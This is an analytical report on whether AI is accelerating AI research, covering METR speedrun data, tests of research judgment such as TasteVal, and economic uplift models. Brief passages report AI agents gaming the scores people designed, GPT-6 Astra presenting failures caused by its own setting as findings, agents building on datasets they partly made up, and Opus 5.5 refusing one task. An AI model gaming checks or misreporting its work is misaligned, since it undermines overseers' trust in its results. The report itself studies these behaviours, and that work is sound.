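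Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. All four agents were specialized systems rather than general coding assistants like Claude Code, and METR rated their ideas as shallow or moderate. Recent human records looked much the same, and four cases are too few to show a difference. One agent discovered that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR couldn't tell how much people had guided the agents, how much computing the agents had used or how many attempts had failed. In July, METR (2026) added that reports of such contributions are biased toward successes.

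METR also tried to estimate how much human work the records had taken. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours per 1% of speed-up, most of it spent on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder. The total speed-up by then was 33-fold, which at that rate would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

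At the rate implied by METR's estimate, a fourfold speed-up would take more than 2,000 hours, whereas a skilled person achieves one in four to eight hours on Anthropic's test. METR stresses that its estimate is very uncertain, and early improvements probably took less work than later ones. Still, a difference of several hundredfold is hard to explain unless Anthropic's starting code leaves far more easy improvements to make. This is a good reason to take Anthropic's warning about the 52-fold figure seriously.

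METR also had six models attempt the speedrun, and their contributions were small. Agents have done better in a narrower version, where the aim is to use as few training steps as possible and contestants may change little except the optimizer (the procedure that updates the model's parameters). Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company let OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 work on this version for two weeks in the spring. They made about 10,000 training runs, and Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human result of 2,990.

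The human record later fell to 2,600 steps, perhaps with help from AI. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models over 153 autonomous runs. Much as in the weak-to-strong project, it scores them by the share of a gap they close, in this case between a standard 3,290 steps and the human record. Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, closed 82% of the gap in just under nine days. Opus 5 came second with 54%. The best models are therefore strong competitors, but none matched the human record.

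### What a clear score leaves out

Someone with a well-defined problem, a reliable way to score solutions and money for computing can now let Claude search for a solution, and often get a good one within days. METR gives several reasons why success on such problems may not carry over to building frontier models. For example, what helps a small model may not help a large one, and basic training is only part of the work. Models may also have seen relevant ideas in their training data, so a good score may partly reflect memory.

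An outside test of Mythos Preview reduced that last problem by using an unpublished machine-learning task, though this task also had a clear score and quick feedback. Anthropic reports that the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to devise, test and implement those four. They also saw Mythos Preview misjudge the quality of its own ideas, test its hypotheses too little and draw overconfident conclusions. These weaknesses and a tight time limit kept it from finding the fifth insight.

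Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in AI safety research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing scores that agents can pursue without gaming them. In their project, people designed the scores and still missed every trick the agents found. Many research questions have no obvious score, so choosing what to measure is part of the research. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR tried it on a more open-ended research task and saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

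## Tests of research judgment

In both of those experiments, people chose the problem and Claude could check its progress against a score. A researcher investigating an unexplained result has no such score, and has to decide what to try next, which results to trust and when to give up. "When AI builds itself" reports one test of these decisions. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so the test is much better for comparing models than for comparing them with people.

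### The next-step test

Anthropic used real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers were working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding the cause of repeated crashes in training or of a model's low benchmark score. The test had three steps:

1. Anthropic found 129 moments where the researcher took a detour, a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track.
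2. It showed a model only the work from before the detour and asked what it would do next.
3. A Claude judge, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

This choice of moments favors the model. Suppose a model and a researcher each pick a sensible next step 80% of the time, independently of each other. The model still picks well at 80% of the moments where the researcher picked badly, so it wins most of those comparisons. It can rarely do better than a draw when the researcher picked well.

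Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison with people. Anthropic also repeated it on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, to check whether the judge was biased toward Claude. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, whereas a judge that always favored Claude would have preferred them here too.

Combining the two results gives a rough overall comparison. If one decision in ten were a detour and the rest were strong moves, the judge would prefer the model in about 24% of cases (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). Detours would have to make up more than two thirds of decisions for the model to reach 50%. The model wouldn't necessarily do worse than the researcher in the other 76%, because it may often suggest the same strong move, which can't count as better. The estimate is also rough because many real decisions are neither detours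 nor strong moves. Still, the 64% is not evidence that Mythos Preview had better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, but the sample is small. A rough 95% interval for a percentage is:

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With *n* = 129, this gives 42% to 60% for Opus 4.5 and 56% to 72% for Mythos Preview. The intervals overlap slightly, but the difference between the models can still be real. If each model had been tested on its own random sample of moments, the interval for the 13-point rise would be about 1 to 25 points.

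Both models were tested on the same moments, which probably makes the evidence for the rise a little stronger. Mythos Preview won about 17 more of them than Opus 4.5. If the winner changed at 41 moments, 29 times in Mythos Preview's favor and 12 times against it, two equally good models would produce a split that uneven only about once in 80 tries. If the winner changed at 65 moments, they would produce a gap of 17 or more about once in 20 tries. So the improvement is probably real, though its size is very uncertain. The result would be less certain still if several moments came from the same session or researcher.

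The test may also be unfair to the older model. The researchers were working with Claude when they went wrong, and Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's newest public model until early February. If some of them were following Claude's suggestions, the test used moments when an older Claude gave bad advice. That would lower Opus 4.5's score and exaggerate the rise.

Another weakness is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge had access to the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to estimate the outcome of the model's. It could easily identify a suggestion that pointed toward the eventual answer, but might underrate a different good idea. Anthropic's chart includes a "practical ceiling", the score of an ideal answer written by a model that was given the whole session. This helps show how high a realistic score could be, but it relies on the same judge.

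The 20% result shows that the judge doesn't always favor Claude, but it could still have a milder bias. This matters because Hong found in November that models preferred their own output to better human work. Favaro and Clark call the result "an early signal", which seems about right.

### TasteVal

An outside test avoids the guessing by running the experiments that models propose. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight tasks in AI development, such as curating training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. They keep these tasks secret but published another that they didn't use. It requires the model to select 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A small language model then trains on the selection, and the score is how well that small model predicts new text.

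The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results but may not write or run any code. A separate agent, always Opus 4.8, does the programming for every model and for the human experts, so a model can't score higher just because it is a better programmer. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip and 120 hours in total.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with recent experience at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same budgets as the models and no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The best human attempt at each task was the baseline. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

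Jaffe and Sherburn found a multiplier of 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The model was therefore probably better than the best experts at this, but possibly only slightly. The result is based on seven tasks because Opus 5.5 refused an eighth. Including computing, its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts.

TasteVal also gives an idea of how much Anthropic's choice of moments helped the models. Opus 4.5, which did slightly better than Anthropic's researchers in the next-step test, had a multiplier of 0.14 on four of the TasteVal tasks, meaning the experts needed only about a seventh as much computing power to match its result.

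The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. However, the quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two trends are compatible because late improvements often take a lot of computing, so a small gain in quality can greatly raise the multiplier. Suppose an expert gets 95% of the way to a final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that scores about 5% higher throughout reaches the same final score in 20 hours, which gives it a multiplier of two.

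Even on these tasks, models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same training run, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time, and it rarely dropped an idea partway.

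A model with good research judgment can also skip experiments whose outcomes it can predict. A separate test measured how well models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They have closed about half the gap between guessing that each score will match the previous one and making the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would not close 90% of the gap until 2030.

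Models also did worse without a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks, telling the model that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score, so they might also have done worse without it.

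### Choosing what to study

In both tests the model starts with a problem someone else chose, so neither measures the ability that Favaro and Clark consider most clearly missing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project from Anthropic's Fellows Program, comes closer. Models had to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and a pick counted as correct if it matched the preference of experienced researchers. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Opus 5, which is at the frontier on general agentic tests, did about as well as random guessing. The test used only 92 pairs of proposals, so each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

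The human figure comes after a lot of filtering. When researchers first rated the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53%. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements, kept only the preferences they were confident about, and dropped pairs with similar scores. The experts might therefore not be much more consistent than the models on ordinary choices between proposals. Nobody carried out the proposals, so it also isn't known whether the experts were right.

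In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven recent papers on language technology, proposed five inexpensive experiments per paper, predicted the results and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. Three AI models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. About 5% of completed experiments opened a new direction.

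The models were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice matched the judges' favorite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment they had written down first. Without human researchers to compare them with, it's hard to say how bad this is. The result suggests that models can supply plenty of decent experiments but add little by ranking them. Anthropic's staff already have more ideas than they can pursue, so ranking may be the more useful skill.

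### Research without a clear score

Two studies tested models on whole pieces of work with no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model access, plus money for computing, to answer each question. The original authors reviewed the agent's papers as they would any other submission.

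The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small datasets, some of which they had made up. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with less than half of their model budget spent.

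The test covered only two questions, and the authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on the same questions, but the agents finished with time and money left, so the short deadline doesn't explain the failures. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own coding tool and saw nearly all the same problems.

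Epoch AI's tests covered more ordinary work. Its October round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Graders checked each result against a list of requirements that Epoch AI expects its employees to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A person still has to find and fix what is wrong, so this score doesn't mean that 65% of the work was automated. Epoch AI dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably on the first attempt.

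The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the tested models, although its own limit had caused them.

By November, Fable 5.2 had raised the best score to about 82%. But Hong still found that models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

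Newer models explain only part of the difference between these failures and Opus 5.5 beating experts on TasteVal. Opus 4.8, whose papers the authors rejected, came close to the best experts on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84. Fable 5.1, which fell short of Epoch AI's standard, scored 1.68. Both models did well on TasteVal and badly on the other tests, so the tasks themselves must matter a lot.

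In TasteVal, a model that misreads a result soon gets another score that can correct it. In the other two studies, the model had to decide for itself whether an answer was good enough. The results from the messy versions of TasteVal also fit this explanation. The studies therefore don't conflict, and they suggest that current models are good at choosing the next experiment when feedback is quick and clear, but much worse at judging whether a finished piece of research has shown anything.

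### Whether progress needs better judgment

Favaro and Clark claim that AI development can accelerate without better judgment because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. They recall Edison's saying that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argue that AI is automating the perspiration. In their view, the speed of research depends mostly on how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly the results come back. People could then spend most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of the work that involves setting directions.

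TasteVal offers some support for this. Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. But none of the experts' submissions did either. Most combined known methods, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% substantially changed a known method. Skilled people evidently made good progress on these problems without inventing anything, as they mostly had in the NanoGPT speedrun.

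But each of these problems came with a fixed goal and a limited budget, which left little room to try a new idea and no room to choose a better question. The results support the claim that most progress *on a given problem* is incremental, but they can't show how much of a company's progress comes from working on the right problems.

A bigger weakness is that incremental work also takes judgment. "Seeing what breaks" means telling a real effect from a faulty setup, which is where GPT-6 Astra went wrong in the pilot experiment. "Trying again" requires noticing that the current approach has failed, which the agents that wrote the two rejected papers did not do well. If people still have to make these judgments, they do more than set directions.

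This could greatly affect the gain. Suppose setting directions takes 5% of researchers' time and agents do the rest without supervision. Each person can then direct 20 times as much work. If checking results and stopping bad projects takes another 20%, the limit falls to four times. Poor judgment also wastes computing power. If chips are scarce, a model with a multiplier of 0.5 takes twice as long as an expert to get the same result on the same hardware, even if it uses little human time.

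Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, makes a related objection to the idea that AI will soon improve itself. Many recent gains come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Salvaggio accepts that these gains are real but sees no reason to assume that models are also improving in the other ways self-improvement would require. To improve itself, a model needs something to replace human judgment as the signal of what counts as better.

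Some of the improvement does carry over to work that is hard to check. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.5 in the next-step test, where no program could check the answer, and the best score in Epoch AI's hand-graded tests rose by about 17 points between October and November. But the lack of a training signal is a serious problem for teaching a model to choose what to study. If experienced researchers agree only 53% of the time when they first compare proposals, their preferences are a poor guide for training. A project's eventual success would be a better guide, but it can take months to see.

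Salvaggio also argues that many copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas unless something varies their input. This happened in the weak-to-strong project when the agents had no assigned directions. Using models from different companies may not prevent it. For one of the papers in Kanke's study, four models from Anthropic and OpenAI all put the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or in teams. But in the weak-to-strong project, vague directions seemed to prevent convergence, and people could write them quickly. Convergence is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that AI can improve itself without people than to doubt that a company can speed up with people in charge.

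Favaro and Clark also reply that judgment may improve, just as models got better at solving linguistic riddles and reasoning about what other people believe. They acknowledge that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can achieve this. The next-step test and TasteVal suggest that some parts of judgment are already improving, especially choosing the next experiment for a given goal. There is much less evidence of progress in choosing the goal.

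Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's recent growth rate into a model from the AI Futures Project. Better research taste alone was then enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. But this assumes that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, including the choice of problems, improve just as fast.

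## Economic models: from more code to faster research

Eight times as much code per engineer doesn't make research eight times as fast, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Economists have standard formulas for how much a gain in one part of a job adds to the whole. The simplest is Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cites to explain why human code review has become a bottleneck. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

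$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding, and coding becomes eight times as fast. The four hours of coding shrink to half an hour, so the day's work takes four and a half hours and the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other four hours would remain, so the researcher could be at most twice as fast.

This calculation assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. But someone who does that mix 1.8 times as fast produces only 1.8 times as much code. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much, so they must have changed their mix of work, and Amdahl's law can't measure the value of that change.

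### What the extra code is worth

In the July note for METR, Kwa tries to estimate researcher uplift from the rise in code. This is serial uplift, equivalent to everyone working faster at everything. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, roughly the median of the figures people consider reasonable. To be cautious, Kwa also assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half.

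The calculation uses a production function, a formula that turns amounts of different inputs into total output. The most common one is called Cobb-Douglas:

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here *Y* is the value of the research, *q_n* is the amount of code, *q_o* is the amount of everything else the researcher produces, and *β* is the share of time that went on coding before AI. Every doubling of the code multiplies the value by 2^*β*, or about 1.41 if *β* is one half. If code rises by a factor *M* and the other work stays the same, the researcher uplift *U* is the new value divided by the old:

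$$U = \frac{(M q_n)^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}}{q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}} = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

This is more than Amdahl's limit of two because extra code can replace some of the other work. A researcher who can't tell which of four designs is best might have Claude build all four instead of spending a day thinking about it. The formula also assumes diminishing returns. Once code output has risen eightfold, an extra line adds only about 35% as much value as it did before the increase.

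Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, distinguish three kinds of uplift, which help to explain why estimates differ so much. They can all be calculated for the researcher in this example, who still spends four hours a day on coding:

- Uplift on old tasks is 1.8 times, since that is how much faster AI makes the work the researcher used to do.
- Uplift in value is 2.8 times.
- Uplift on new tasks is 4.5 times. Without AI, today's four hours of coding would take 32 hours, so the whole day's work would take 36 hours instead of eight.

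Staff may be thinking of uplift on new tasks when they report a fourfold gain. In theory, uplift on old tasks is a lower bound on the gain in value. However, METR (2026) warns that estimates of uplift on old tasks can be too high in practice, because the available data on time savings come from the particular tasks that people use AI for.

The uplift depends heavily on how much of researchers' time coding used to take. The uplift is only 1.9 if that share was 30%, and 3.5 if it was 60%. It exceeds two only if coding took more than a third of the time. Kwa is quite uncertain about the share and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

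### When code can and can't replace other work

Cobb-Douglas assumes a fixed degree to which code can replace other work. A more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, makes this adjustable. With both amounts measured relative to their levels before AI, it is:

$$Y = \left[\beta\, q_n^{\rho} + (1-\beta)\, q_o^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

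The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is low for things that are useful only together, such as left and right shoes, and high for things that replace each other easily, such as butter and margarine. When *σ* = 1, the formula reduces to Cobb-Douglas.

Researchers in this model move their time to wherever it does most good, so total code can rise by more or less than the speed of coding. If AI makes each hour of coding *g* times as productive, then:

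$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Setting *M* to 8 leaves only *g* and *U* to find for each value of *σ*. When *σ* = 2, for example, the equations become *U* = (*g* + 1)/2 and *g*² = 8*U*, which gives *g* ≈ 4.8 and *U* ≈ 2.9. These are some of Kwa's results:

| *σ* | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
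|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code can replace other work, although the speed-up per hour of coding ranges from about four to more than 100. If code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less time on it, so they can only have produced eight times as much code if coding became extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all day coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same output.

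Kwa shows why these effects nearly cancel. When *σ* moves a little away from 1, the logarithm of the uplift changes by roughly:

$$(\sigma - 1)\,\beta\,(1-\beta)\,\ln M \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln M - 1\right)$$

The negative term in the last bracket reflects the smaller speed-up per hour needed to explain the code when *σ* is higher. The positive term reflects that any given speed-up is worth more when researchers can shift their time toward the faster work. The terms cancel when ln *M* = 2, or *M* = *e*² (about 7.39). At eight times the code, raising *σ* by one changes the uplift by only about 2%.

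That is luck, and it won't last if code output keeps growing. At 16 times the old output, the result of the same formula changes by more than a quarter for each unit of *σ*. Kwa's method would then need a good estimate of how easily code replaces other work, which nobody has.

The code count rules out the possibility that research needs code and other work in strictly fixed proportions (*σ* = 0), so that extra code is useless without more of everything else. In that case, even if coding took no time, researchers could spend at most twice as long on the other half of their job, and would need at most twice as much code. If they spent their time sensibly, their code output couldn't rise eightfold. Even *σ* = 0.3 would mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa considers implausibly low. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring how its researchers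 divide their time.

AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. In another version of the model, low-stakes code gets most of the benefit. If AI makes it 27 times as fast to write, for instance, it makes high-stakes code only three times as fast (the cube root). The two kinds of code are also poor replacements for each other. The result depends on how much coding time went to low-stakes code before AI:

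| Low-stakes share of coding time | Speed-up on low-stakes code | Speed-up on high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 times | 2.1 times | 2.33 |
| 50% | 22.6 times | 2.8 times | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 times | 3.6 times | 2.66 |

Kwa rejects shares above this range because they would leave too little time for careful work such as code review and large experiments, and shares below it because they would require even more extreme speed-ups. Within the range, eight times as many lines are worth between 5.4 and 7.1 times as much as the old code, so the correction is fairly small.

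### How the true figure could be below two

These versions all assume that a line of code accomplishes as much as a line of the same kind did before AI. In the Cobb-Douglas version, the uplift falls below two if total lines rose eightfold but the kind of code written before AI rose less than fourfold. Kwa sees three plausible ways this could happen.

The new code may be wordier. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers' code was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a central estimate but calls it sketchy. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code, and the version with low- and high-stakes code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Anthropic could test whether the new code is wordier by having a model delete as many lines as it can from samples of old and new code without changing what the code does, then comparing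 how much each sample shrinks.

The new code may also be barely useful. Cunningham and Whitfill call such work "Cadillac tasks", jobs where AI saves an enormous amount of time but adds much less value. Suppose three eighths of Anthropic's code is ordinary and the rest is worth a tenth as much per line. The eightfold rise is then equivalent to 3.5 times as much ordinary code, and the uplift is 1.9. Kwa replies that each extra line is already worth less than the one before in the models, so discounting the code further needs a separate reason. The code's value also has a lower limit. Someone who spends an hour with AI on a job that would take 25 hours by hand presumably thinks the result is worth at least an hour of ordinary coding. The result is then worth at least 4% as much as ordinary code that takes 25 hours to write by hand.

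That reply depends on researchers spending their time well, which is doubtful. They may write more code because it has become fun or because the company encourages it. Kwa assumes that researchers use their time sensibly and concludes that the code must be valuable. Some readers of Kwa's note argued that someone who doubts that code can replace so much other work could instead conclude that researchers are writing too much of it.

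Readers also pointed out that much of the code may belong to products such as Claude Code. Writing it makes commercial sense but may do little for research. One programmer reported that agents let a team test many more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before.

METR's researchers don't all agree with Kwa either. Nate Rush accepts that a single researcher could plausibly have doubled their output, but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one metric. Rush estimates that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6, close to the 1.55 that Redwood Research estimated in April by other means.

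Kwa still thinks coding agents alone have probably more than doubled what researchers get done, and considers 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate. The true figure could be higher, because AI probably helps with other work. If it makes that work 1.3 times as productive, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

But two modest corrections bring the uplift below two. It is 1.95 if coding took 40% of researchers' time and the new code is 1.5 times as wordy. The code count still makes a substantial gain likely, but a range of about 1.5 to three times seems easier to defend than a firm claim that the gain exceeds two.

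### From one researcher to the whole company

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates Redwood Research published, uses a Cobb-Douglas formula for this as well:

$$\text{pace of AI R\&D} = \text{labor}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

Labor here means how fast people effectively work, and compute means the computing power available for experiments, both relative to a starting level. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If only labor changes, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace through labor alone takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

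The exponents are Greenblatt's judgment, not measurements. Redwood Research considers a labor exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 10 if the exponent is 0.3, or 2.7 if it is 0.7.

There is one more step to the overall speed-up, because models also improve when companies use more computing power to train them. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, the estimates work out as follows:

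| Researcher uplift | Pace of AI R&D | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research's estimate) | 1.27 times | 1.18 times |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.66 times | 1.44 times |
| 2.83 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.77 times | 1.51 times |
| 3.5 | 2 times | 1.66 times |
| 5.3 | 2.5 times | 2 times |

Kwa compares the 3.5 with Anthropic's risk threshold, a doubling caused by AI. But Anthropic defines the threshold by its overall pace of AI progress, so 5.3 is probably the better comparison if Greenblatt's numbers are right.

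*My picture of the present in AI (2026)*, which Greenblatt wrote just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, reaches similar conclusions about somewhat older tools. Greenblatt estimates that AI was as useful to engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as working 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year, but that the overall speed-up was only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Many individual tasks took between a third and a tenth as much of people's own time, but people had also moved toward work where AI helped most, and the resulting code was generally sloppier and less well understood.

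A company can speed up its research a lot without crossing Anthropic's threshold, because gains from buying more chips don't count toward it. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year. If a company had eight times as much computing power in two years and an uplift of 3.52, its research would be about five times as fast, but AI's help to researchers would account for only a factor of two.

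The rule could also fail if labor and computing power replace each other less easily than it assumes. In the extreme case, extra research effort would be useless without more chips. Greenblatt expects the rule to work reasonably well for changes of less than about 30-fold. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily one replaces the other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In a later paper, they and their coauthors call the findings inconclusive.

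### Whether the gains could sustain themselves

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the later paper, examines whether each gain could produce the next. It defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same. This differs from what Anthropic means by recursive self-improvement. Progress could slow down even after AI fully automated research, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI's abilities. Progress could also keep accelerating without full automation, if AI made human researchers efficient enough.

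The process runs in a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort finds better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first number, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (*g_A*) divided by the growth rate of research effort (*g_R*). Cunningham and colleagues set it to one because they estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last number, *ε_C,A*, is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index, where doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so *ε_C,A* is about 6.5.

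The middle number, *ε_R,C*, is how much research effort rises with each additional point of capability. Nobody has measured it well, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with what Anthropic has reported. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Sonnet 3.7, which was released alongside Claude Code. If research effort had risen fourfold over those 16 points, as the March staff poll might suggest, the gain would be ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also measures people's output rather than total research effort, which includes experiments. Greenblatt's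 rule would reduce the gain to about 5% per point.

The threshold is very uncertain. It depends on how much more efficient algorithms become each year, and estimates range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold, with 2.5-fold for the largest models. The 2.5-fold estimate raises the threshold to about 18% per point, while the tenfold estimate implies a return to research of about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%. At that lower threshold, the fourfold poll figure, taken at face value, would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but the lower estimate of 5% would not. The evidence therefore suggests, though not decisively, that no such acceleration had begun by the middle of 2026.

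An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think each point has been adding more to research than earlier ones did. A slight improvement adds little when a model can barely help with research, but it may let a coding agent take over a whole task. On their central figures, two models less than about 4.5 points apart would meet the threshold if the newer one doubled research effort.

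Even if the loop crossed the threshold, it could stall again because AI might improve only some of the algorithms used to train a model. If the total computation is the sum of two processes and AI reduces only one of them, the other eventually accounts for nearly all of the total, as in Amdahl's law. Some algorithms also can't be improved much. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Some of Claude's best results are in making existing code run faster, which is easy to check but may have limited room for improvement.

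Shortages of data or training chips could have the same effect. But better models bring in revenue that pays for more of both, although Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to work more slowly. They also think an acceleration is more likely to begin with skills that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than with everything AI can do.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord points to another limit, which is how long each round of AI improvement takes. Some models of AI progress predict that capabilities would reach infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time for each round rapidly shrinks toward zero. If training and testing a new model kept taking months, progress could still be faster than exponential, but capabilities would never become infinite.

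In a July note (METR, 2026), two of the economists who wrote the paper call the estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how much computing power they use to run models that do research, since Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this. They also suggest an easier way to gather evidence, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

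## Measures of Anthropic's overall pace: company risk reports and METR's assessment

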